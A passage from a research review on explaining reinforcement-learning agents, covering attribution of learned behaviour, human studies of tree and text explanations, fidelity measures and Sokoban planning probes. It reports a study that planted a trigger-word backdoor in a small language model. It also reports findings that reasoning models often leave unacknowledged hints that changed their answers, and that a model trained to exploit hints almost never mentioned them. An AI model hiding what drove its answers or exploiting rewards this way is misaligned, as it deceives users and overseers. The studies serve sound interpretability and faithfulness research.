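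An experience's effect can also reverse after the round ends. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this effect through later rounds and finds experiences in a spacecraft-landing task that look harmful at first but help in the long run. Its formula has one term for the effect on later updates and another for the effect on which data the agent collects.

Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on two simulated robots, letting the altered agents collect new data. The estimates agreed only weakly with retraining, with rank correlations of 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, but a simpler gradient method did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the term for data collection made almost no difference. This fits Rege's result for small learning rates, but the test covered only two rounds, which gave the agents little time to diverge. Liu and colleagues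 caution that the term may matter more in other settings.

### A planted behaviour in a language model

Attribution is easier to test if the cause is already known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small language model with 1.5 billion weights and tried to trace it back, using a test system called BehaviorTrace. Ten written examples taught the model to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then strengthened this behaviour over 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, some of the responses (rollouts) that contained QZXBT received a bonus, and a good attribution method should find those rollouts.

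In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal confirmed that these rollouts mattered. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

The first test scored whole training steps. Nautiyal compared several estimators that look for the planted behaviour with a control that ranks steps only by the size of their gradients. The control has no information about the behaviour. The table shows what share of the top-ranked rollouts had really received the bonus, in three runs that differed only in their random numbers:

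| Run | Best targeted estimator | Gradient size alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.086 |

The targeted estimators did more than four times as well as chance, but the control, gradient size, did about as well, so the result doesn't show that targeting helped. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and gets no learning signal if they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward between responses, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients.

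Among the early steps that changed the model, no method did noticeably better than chance. But this comparison could hardly have shown a difference, because every rollout in a step shared one gradient. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11.

Nautiyal therefore calculated a separate gradient for each response. The logs didn't contain the original text, so this test used new responses from the partly trained model. By then, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, and those without it were mostly ones to which the model assigned low probability. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned to their words worked at least as well as any gradient method.

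The next table shows the results after a correction for this. Each number is how often a response with QZXBT ranked above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance:

| Run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

A researcher would conclude that the gradient's direction is useless after doing only run 1, but that it works better than the gradient's size after doing only run 2. The conclusion can also change when the model stays the same. When run 2's model generated new responses, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than chance.

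One signal appeared in all three runs when Nautiyal compared the gradient for the word QZXBT alone with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. Their similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With an artificial target that put the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Whole-response gradients probably hide the signal because most of a response has nothing to do with the planted word.

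This result is promising, but it doesn't yet identify which rollout taught the behaviour. It shows that gradients for the same unusual word are similar in similar contexts, but a habit such as flattering the user has no single word to isolate. The study also tested only one small model and one training algorithm, and the gradient-size problem may be less severe for PPO. A simple text search would have found nearly all the planted rollouts, so the experiment is more useful for detecting false successes than for measuring how useful attribution could be.

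### What an exact history would cost

A tree is exact if it agrees with the network it came from on every observation, a single condition that can be checked. Whether a history of learning is exact depends on what one assumes would have happened without the experience in question. Replaying a fixed log gives a definite result, but retraining involves new random choices and so gives a range of outcomes. Nautiyal's three main runs had identical settings, but the finished models produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Measuring the effect of one rollout against such variation would require training many models with it and many without it.

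Exact replay is feasible for a table when experiences are omitted one at a time. Doing this for each of the driving agent's 75,614 bad experiences would take about 26 billion small updates. But there are about 2.9 billion pairs of bad experiences, and each pair would need its own replay of the log. Irfan and colleagues therefore searched only groups connected with the explained situation or the situations that follow it, so their smallest groups are the smallest among those candidates. For a network that learns from millions of experiences, testing each one by retraining would take millions of training runs. Researchers can instead retrain without a few large groups, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, or use gradient estimates, which take little computation but need checking against retraining.

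Removing experiences also can't reveal the effect of experiences an agent never had. Agent A learned to move right in a corridor where the coin was always in cell 4. If we omit any one episode, it still learns to move right from the rest, so every episode appears to have no influence. Langosco and colleagues had to add a few levels with a moved coin to the CoinRun agent's training data and retrain it to find out that such levels would change its behaviour.

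## What people can do with each kind of explanation

Someone who wants to predict a car's next move needs different information from someone who wants to know where it is going. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test whether people can use an explanation for tasks such as these. Most studies with human participants instead measure how satisfied or confident people feel, which doesn't show whether the explanation helps them do the task.

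Gyevnar and Towers divide the tasks into debugging and teamwork. In debugging, a person might predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or work out what would have to change for it to act differently. In teamwork, a person and an agent have to get something done together. The tasks also differ in how far an exact tree can answer them:

| Task | Example in the corridor | Does an exact tree give the answer? |
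|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The coin is in cell 1 and agent A is in cell 3. Which way does it move? | Yes |
| Find a change that alters the action | Where would the coin have to be for agent B to move right from cell 3? | Yes |
| Find a faulty rule | Does agent A ever walk away from the coin? | Yes, if the reader knows that this is a fault |
| Identify the goal | Is agent A trying to reach the exit? | Only in part, since several goals fit its rule |
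| Work with the agent | Should a partner fetch the coin, or will agent A get it? | Only if the reader works out several moves ahead |

Finding a faulty rule is a common reason for debugging, but Gyevnar and Towers don't list it as a separate task. They consider trees well suited to the second task because a reader can imagine a different input and follow the tree again. They also warn that predicting single actions may have little practical value when an agent takes thousands of actions to reach its goal.

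### Predicting actions from a tree

A small tree helps people predict actions. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports a study in which 231 people were asked to predict what a self-driving car would do on a simulated three-lane highway. The car's policy was a tree of depth three, taken from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified. Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree, a paragraph generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, or a program of if-else statements. All four contained the same rules, so the study compares formats, not degrees of exactness.

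Participants watched eight-second clips of the car and chose its next few actions from five options. They answered four questions without an explanation and then the same four with one, rating their confidence each time on a scale from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer added its confidence rating to the total and a wrong answer subtracted it. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.4 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gained 1.2 points on that question.

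Tambwekar and Gombolay estimate that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the original text. Compared with the simplified text, the tree raised the score by 2.5 more points and the program by 1.4 more. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program.

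The best format may depend on the reader. Text did relatively better among people with little experience of computer science than among those with more. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so they alone probably don't account for the tree's overall lead. Some people disliked the program. An earlier version of the study, Tambwekar and Gombolay's *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), quotes one participant who called it "functionally useless" for the task.

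People can also follow a tree correctly without understanding what its rules mean. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted a tree to an agent that plays Ms. Pacman and asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four situations. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen. One path gives action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone who can compare numbers can follow this path, but it doesn't mention dots or ghosts. A language model asked to explain the path in words mostly repeated the comparisons.

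Qian and colleagues also marked answers against the tree rather than the agent it imitates, so a participant could get every question right and still mispredict the agent wherever the two differ. This problem didn't arise in the highway study, because the tree was the car's policy and its inputs had a plain meaning.

### Complete trees and lists of differences

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tests whether a tree that lists only the departures from a familiar policy is easier to use than a complete one. It might be, since people tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another. The paper defines both kinds of explanation in terms of π, the policy to be explained, and π′, a policy the reader already knows. A complete explanation gives π(s) in every state s. A contrastive explanation gives π(s) only where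 it differs from π′(s), and elsewhere refers the reader to the known policy.

Suppose a reader already knows agent A's rule, "move right". The complete tree for agent B gives "right" if the coin is to the agent's right and "left" otherwise. The contrastive tree gives "same as agent A" in the first case and "left" in the second. Both trees have one test, so the contrastive tree is no simpler here. It can be much simpler when the known policy is complicated and the new one differs from it in a few simple cases.

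In the study, participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice in a 20 × 20 maze. Alice moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if blocked. Participants then saw another player's position and a tree, and predicted that player's move. The policies came from randomly generated rules, not reinforcement learning, and each tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the states tested. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten.

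The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and used response time as their main measure. The table shows the results for each combination of sizes:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
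| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | Neither |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither | Neither |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The contrastive tree had no significant advantage on any measure, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. Half of the contrastive questions ended at a leaf marked "same as Alice", where participants had to apply a second rule to get the answer. They probably hadn't forgotten Alice's policy, since 98% answered a check question about it correctly.

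This is consistent with the evidence that people like contrastive answers to why-questions. Those answers give the reason for one action, whereas Narayanan and colleagues used the contrast to shorten a description of the whole policy and then asked participants for a prediction. They also excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can read a decision tree after brief training.

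Neither this study nor the highway study tested trees as large as learned policies often need. The largest tree here had ten leaves, while VIPER's tree for Atari Pong had 769 nodes. Narayanan and colleagues expect complete trees much larger than theirs to be very hard to understand, which could shift the advantage to contrastive ones.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

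- The first agent earned 1 for every dot it ate.
- The second earned 1 for every energy pill and 1 for every ghost it ate while the pill made the ghosts edible.
- The third earned 0.5 for every time step it survived.
- The fourth lost 0.5 for every time step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. In each question, they saw a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision there, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

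| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four correct | Average confidence | Average understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar training situation | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 3.23 |

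Only the videos led to accuracy well above chance for all four goals. Accuracy with the videos still ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots, which participants often mistook for the ghost hunter. The two strategies overlap, so short clips of them may look much the same.

The overall accuracy for expected rewards is misleading because one agent raised it. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to die in 50.5% of cases, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. Accuracy for the other three agents averaged about 30%. The result for the statement of the next action has a similar weakness. Participants identified the surviving agent in 46.5% of cases, but they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, more often than any other goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe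 that an agent is trying to stay alive.

Saliency maps seem to have misled people. The most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, participants most often took the agent whose goal was to die for one that ate dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the viewer and the network treat the same features as important for that goal. A ghost matters both to an agent that avoids it and to one that tries to get caught, so highlighting the ghost doesn't distinguish them.

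Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, though it was somewhat informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for answers marked "unconfident" to 60% for those marked "very confident". With the statement of the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of these were correct. They also felt they understood this explanation almost as well as the videos, although they did little better than chance with it.

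Of the four explanations, the statement of the next action is the closest to an exact mapping, because it gives the agent's action for one observation without simplification. Its poor result fits the argument that people can infer little about a goal from an action alone. But none of the four was a tree or a program, so the study didn't test how well people can identify goals from a complete policy. A tree also contains the conditions for each action and the actions for other observations. A reader of agent B's tree can see that the agent responds to the coin, which they couldn't tell just from knowing that it moved right.

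An exact tree for Ms. Pacman would be much too large to show in a survey because the agents receive images. A fairer comparison would need a game with a short list of named inputs, so that people could try to identify the goal from either a readable exact tree or a video.

The study also does not establish why the videos worked. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation, and suggest that a statement of the next action can sometimes serve as that baseline. Compared with such a statement, the videos improved accuracy by 24 percentage points. But nobody in the study watched an ordinary recording of the agent's next moves. Perhaps people can identify a goal by watching an agent act, and how the method selects the clip matters little.

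Because the clips come from training, they have the same limitation as other recordings of behaviour. Towers and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it matched the reward used in training, which an agent may not have learned to pursue. A participant who noticed that the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level would have been marked wrong. This probably matters less for their Ms. Pacman agents, because the researchers chose goals that should lead to visibly different play.

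### Anticipating a partner

There is less evidence about working with an agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) includes a study in which 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks. Participants used both a summary of the coordination and side-by-side graphs of each agent's policy. They gave more correct answers with the summary, but their ratings only slightly favoured it. The paper suggests this may be because the graphs' flowchart style was more familiar.

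The separate graphs were simplified versions of the policies, with each agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted, so this wasn't a test of exact explanations either. Still, the result suggests that people find it hard to work out what a group will do by combining descriptions of its individual agents. With an exact tree for each agent, they would have to do the same work and read more detail.

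In the study that added the agent's next step to causal chains, knowing that step helped participants most when they had to choose their own action to support the agent. A more direct test of teamwork would use the measures Gyevnar and Towers propose, such as the team's score or how often teammates get in each other's way. They point out that a team can score well without any explanation, so the test also needs a comparison group that gets none.

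### Feeling informed and being informed

The evaluation of PolicyExplainer, which uses a tree to answer questions, relied almost entirely on participants' own judgement. Ten students compared its diagrams with a text version that listed every condition for an action. With each version, they studied nine explanations and told the researcher when they thought they had understood. This took 40 to 59 seconds on average with the diagrams, depending on the type of question. It took 56 to 98 seconds with the text, not counting attempts that participants abandoned.

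All ten students preferred the diagrams and rated them 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and for increasing their trust in the agent. But Mishra and colleagues stopped timing when participants felt they understood, and didn't check whether they did. The students also explored the robot that carries only one box at a time, and reported that the explanations helped them make sense of its odd behaviour. Making sense of odd behaviour is close to finding a faulty rule, but the researchers didn't count how many participants found the rule or compare them with a group that used the text.

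Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines tried the system on an agent that recommends drug combinations. They found it clear, and two valued the questions for making them consider alternatives. One researcher concluded from a cluster of similar states that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. No one has tested whether such conclusions are correct or would improve a treatment decision.

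The students disliked text and the highway participants liked it, probably because the texts differed. The method compared with PolicyExplainer produced long lists of conditions, while Tambwekar and Gombolay had simplified their text. However, the version that the highway participants found most useful was not the one that helped them most. Similarly, people preferred SySLLM's text to video clips but were no better at recognising an agent with it.

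Ratings can also depend on factors unrelated to the explanation. Before the highway questions, some participants watched a video of the car reaching the finish line and others watched it crash, although the car followed the same policy in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude towards the explainable agent, but they predicted its actions just as well.

Studies of explainable AI outside reinforcement learning have tested this gap with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but don't help with the task. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), actionable explanations significantly improved people's performance, but people did not rate them significantly differently from placebos. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports an average error per choice of 2.52 with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with no explanation. Studies that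 collect only opinions, such as van der Waa and colleagues' pilot survey or the expert study in *CausalXRL*, cannot detect such a difference.

Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance, because people's opinions of an explanation affect whether they will adopt it. Some of PolicyExplainer's participants gave up on the text before they could learn anything from it. Comparing ratings with performance also shows where people are confident but wrong. Someone who relies on a wrong idea of the agent's goal could be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

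## Testing a strategy description against the policy

People can feel sure of a wrong explanation, so it helps to check a description before relying on it. This is possible only if some behaviour by the policy would make the description false. "Agent A moves towards the coin" can be checked because it predicts a particular move on every observation. Someone who says "Agent A wants the coin" and then sees the agent walk away from it can always add that the agent wants the exit more, so no behaviour would prove the description false.

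### Fidelity over a chosen set of observations

To score a description, one lists the actions d(o) that it allows on each observation o. One also chooses a distribution D, which gives every observation a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The description's fidelity is then

F = Σ D(o) × π(d(o) | o)

Here π(d(o) | o) is the probability that the policy takes one of the allowed actions. Agents A and B never choose at random, so for them this probability is always 1 or 0, and F is the weighted share of observations on which the description is right.

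For agent A in training, "moves towards the coin" has a fidelity of 100%. The fidelity falls to 43% if the agent starts in cell 2 and the coin is equally likely to be in cell 0, 1, 3 or 4. With the coin in cell 0 or cell 1, the agent makes two moves in each case before it reaches the exit, both away from the coin. With the coin in cell 3 it makes one move, and with the coin in cell 4 it makes two, all towards the coin. Over the four cases, three of its seven moves fit the description.

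| Observations for agent A | "Moves towards the coin" | "Moves right" |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with the coin in cell 4 | 100% | 100% |
| All 16, weighted equally | 62.5% | 100% |
| Episodes from cell 2, coin placed at random | 43% | 100% |
| Only those with the coin to the left | 0% | 100% |

All the figures in the middle column are correct for the same agent. The description fails exactly when the coin is to the left, so a tester who gives those observations 1% of the weight will report 99% fidelity.

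Comparison with the last column shows that, in training, "moves towards the coin" does no better than predicting "right" every time, so its perfect score is no evidence that the coin matters. A description can also score well by ruling nothing out. For example, "moves left or right" has a fidelity of 100% for any agent in the corridor.

For a small tree, a solver can check a description on every observation, as in formal verification, so testers don't have to choose D. For larger policies, they usually have to sample observations from D. If a description is wrong on 1% of observations, 300 independent draws will miss every error about 5% of the time. More draws reduce this risk, but they can't reveal errors on observations that have no weight in D.

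### From sentences to rules

Descriptions in ordinary language are harder to score because they are vague about some observations and silent about others. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built a system that turns its own written explanations into rules and then tests the rules. It uses stored records of the agent's observations, actions and rewards:

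1. A language model translates a question, such as when the agent takes a certain action, into a database query that finds the relevant records.
2. A program replaces each number in the records with a level such as "low" or "high". An expert can set the thresholds, or the program can take them from small decision trees that predict the action from one input at a time.
3. The program groups similar records, drops rare combinations and keeps the levels that the remaining records in a group have in common. A fixed template turns these into a sentence, for example that the speed is high and the distance is low.
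4. For the test, each condition becomes a rule, weighted by how often the condition and the action occurred together. The rules choose the action with the largest total weight. If no condition matches the situation, they use the nearest one.

Terra and colleagues measure how often the rules choose the recorded action and how well the agent performs when the rules control it. They also count the records that match no condition and the conditions that appear under more than one action.

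The last count detects explanations that fit the records but don't help predict the agent's actions. Suppose the only available levels for agent B were "the coin is near" and "the coin is far". The system could then generate one explanation that agent B moves right when the coin is near or far, and another that it moves left when the coin is near or far.

Dropping rare combinations shortens an explanation but leaves more behaviour unexplained, much as a higher commitment threshold does in the policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues. Terra and colleagues also had three language models write the sentences, but the models left out some of the information. The rules performed satisfactorily on certain tasks, so a readable explanation can sometimes replace the policy, though not in general.

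### A number for a single behaviour

Sometimes the question is how strongly a policy shows one particular habit. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure m(π) as any function that turns a policy into a single number, with a larger number meaning more of the behaviour. Their practical examples average some function of the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating, the set contains observations with a vehicle close ahead, and the measure is

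m(π) = average of [1 − π(slower | o)]

If the policy slows down with a probability of 0.9 on one such observation and 0.5 on another, m is (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3. A policy that never slows down scores 1, but so does a policy that always changes lanes to avoid the vehicle ahead, which is not tailgating. Researchers therefore need to check that the name of a measure fits what it measures, just as they need to check the name of an intention.

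A measure can also compare two observations. With the agent in cell 3, one such measure is the probability of moving right when the coin is in cell 4 minus the probability of moving right when the coin is in cell 1. This is 1 − 0 = 1 for agent B and 1 − 1 = 0 for agent A. Two observations are enough to distinguish the agents without running an episode, because one can feed the policy an observation that training never produced.

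The measure proposed by Rachum and colleagues specifies what needs explaining, and they state that they "do not implement an explainability method". They demonstrate the measure on six hand-picked highway observations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up led to a crash two steps later. They track the probability of those actions through training. In the run they describe, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. After about 4 million time steps, it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalty for crashes.

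They propose finding which experiences raised such a measure by substituting it for the single action in Hu and colleagues' gradient scores, but leave this to future work. It should be feasible, since the measure depends smoothly on the network's weights.

Choosing which observations to test is the hard part. One policy may overtake when the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away and another at 10 metres, so a measure based only on the 20-metre case would give the second policy a misleadingly low score. A policy may also respond arbitrarily to observations it never receives. This may not matter if the observation is impossible, but agent A's response to a coin on its left matters as soon as someone moves the coin.

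### Similar rules, different actions

*Auditability Is Not One Property*, by Liu Hung Ming, tests whether agents behave alike when their records yield similar rules. It uses eight agents trained on CartPole and eight on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing itself upwards. A single CartPole run records about 97,646 steps, too many for a person to read, so a program extracts the rules. It divides each of the four inputs into four ranges, which gives 256 possible conditions, and keeps a rule if the agent took the same action under a condition at least eight times and at least 70% of the time.

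Liu separates auditability into six properties and finds that an agent or its record can have some of them without the others:

| Property | What it requires | Result on CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | The record is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed |
| Lossless coding | A compressed copy restores the record exactly | Passed, but the file was 8.4% larger than with ordinary compression |
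| Rule coverage | The rules apply to new steps | An agent's own rules covered 47.7% on average |
| Behavioural agreement | Two agents choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% for the pair tested |
| Composition quality | The combined rules of all eight agents control the cart well | An average return of 206 out of 500, compared with 331 for the agents themselves |
| Value-model reliability | Estimated returns are good enough to choose actions by | Failed, with an average return of 9 |

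Rule overlap is the number of rules that two agents share, divided by the total number of distinct rules they have. It averaged 0.56 over the 28 pairs of CartPole agents. Liu compared the behaviour of only one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. The two agents' rule sets had 77 conditions in common and gave the same action for each.

On 10,000 fresh states, half from each agent's own runs, the two policies chose the same action 51.38% of the time. Always predicting the more common action in each half would have been right 51.32% of the time, so one agent's choice was practically no help in predicting the other's.

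A possible reason is that each agent acted almost without variation in states that the other had reached. In the 5,000 states that the second agent had reached, the first pushed the cart in one direction 4,994 times, while the second pushed in each direction about equally often. In the states that the first agent had reached, the second always pushed in the opposite direction.

The ranges may also be too coarse. Two agents can share the most common action under a condition and still disagree on many of the individual states it covers. The program also took its rules from actions the agents sampled during training, which may differ from the finished policies' preferred actions. When Liu relabelled the Acrobot records with preferred actions before extracting the rules, the combined rules' average return rose from −443 to −142.

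Another experiment shows that coverage can rise while fidelity falls. Liu trained some CartPole agents that were forced to obey rules extracted from their own earlier behaviour. The share of new steps covered by the rules rose from 47.7% to 76.1%, but agreement between the rules and the trained network on those steps fell from 88.7% to 67.6%. On average, 68% of the evidence for the final rules came from actions the rules had forced, and the program never withdrew a rule. The agents had little chance to contradict the rules while the program was collecting evidence for them.

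The study covers only two simple tasks and one way of dividing the inputs, and the agreement figure comes from a single pair. It shows that similar rules can coexist with nearly unrelated behaviour, but not how often this happens.

### Giving a language model the path through a tree

A language model asked to explain an agent's action may invent a reason. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to limit this by basing the explanation on a surrogate decision tree, which they fit to the agent with DAGGER. They prompt the language model with the conditions on the current state's path through the tree, the action, and a description of the environment.

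One of their environments is a search-and-rescue task with a medic and an engineer, who clears rubble. When the engineer heads east, it may be going to explore a room or to clear rubble. The paths can distinguish these cases, because the tree for a searching agent mostly tests which rooms are unexplored, while the tree for a rescuing agent tests where the rubble is.

The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. The table gives an expert's marks for GPT-4's answers about searching agents that were pursuing a long-term goal, with 20 cases for each kind of input:

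| What the language model received | Strategy correct | Goal correct | Next action correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 90% | 25% | 95% |
| Sample of states and actions | 40% | 5% | 60% |
| Neither | 20% | 15% | 65% |

The path helped a great deal with the strategy and the next action, but the model still got the goal wrong in three out of four cases. For rescuing agents with a short-term goal, the path was less useful than the sample of states and actions. The model predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the sample.

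Zhang and colleagues also report significantly fewer invented statements with tree paths. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported the same result in a comparison of 30 explanations. In that comparison, explanations written from five examples of the agent's behaviour contained more factual errors than those written with no information about its behaviour. Such errors matter because the people in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to notice invented facts. The language models in both studies are several generations old, so current ones may invent less even without tree paths.

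But even a language model that adds nothing to the path can give a wrong explanation. The path comes from a surrogate, which may predict a different action from the one the agent takes, and some of the path's conditions may be redundant. For example, when the coin is in cell 4, the condition that agent B is in cell 2 or 3 is redundant, but a language model could infer from it that the agent moves right because it is already near the exit.

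*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests the more basic question of whether a language model understands the environment. A model checker analyses every state of a small environment and computes exact answers to questions such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether the goal is still reachable. A program then marks the language model's answers against these. The program prioritises hard questions, such as comparing two almost equally promising states.

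Across seven environments, a reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model passed 70%, while a model with a billion weights did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker call passing such tests a necessary condition for faithful explanations, because a model that is wrong about the environment can't reliably explain an agent's choices in it. Passing isn't sufficient, though. With agent A in cell 3 and the coin in cell 1, a language model would pass by answering that left is the best way to get the coin, but this doesn't explain why agent A goes right.

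### Plans inside Sokoban agents

"It plans a route before it moves" describes what happens inside a policy. Fidelity can't test this description, because an agent that only reacts to each situation could make the same moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had built a planning procedure into the agent's network.

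Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained small classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from these numbers whether a box would later leave a square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent itself would enter each square. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, and their predictions across the board often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

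A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also altered the supposed plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes. The table shows the average success rates:

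| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because almost any disturbance sometimes diverted the agent. In the third layer, though, the gap is much too large for this to explain it. Changing what the probes identified as a plan usually changed the agent's route to match.

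Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in a similar network without using probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, and 59 of the network's 96 channels are "path channels", which hold planned movements. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Clearing the path channels' memory at each step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also cleared just 37 path channels, chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

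Taufeeque and colleagues could partly follow how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40 × 40 board.

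These experiments support a claim about planning much more strongly than recordings could. But they depended on a network that was convenient to study because its numbers correspond to squares of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. A plan also shows where a box is going, but not which reward the agent is pursuing.

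### Whether written reasoning reflects the answer

Reinforcement learning trains many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, reads like the policy's own explanation of its answer. The explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

One test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint caused the change, and researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). A model that had learned to exploit the hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

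Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

Part of the variation comes from the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young had earlier applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also depends on whether one reads the model's reasoning or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user didn't.

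The hint test covers only the cause that researchers inserted. A model might acknowledge the hint and still give a false account of everything else. Another approach is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models puzzles that required following a chain of two to six invented facts and writing down the name found at each step. They tested the steps in two ways:

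- They replaced a name in the written reasoning with a different one and let the model continue.
- They left the text alone but replaced the network's activity at that name with its activity from a run in which the step had produced the different name.

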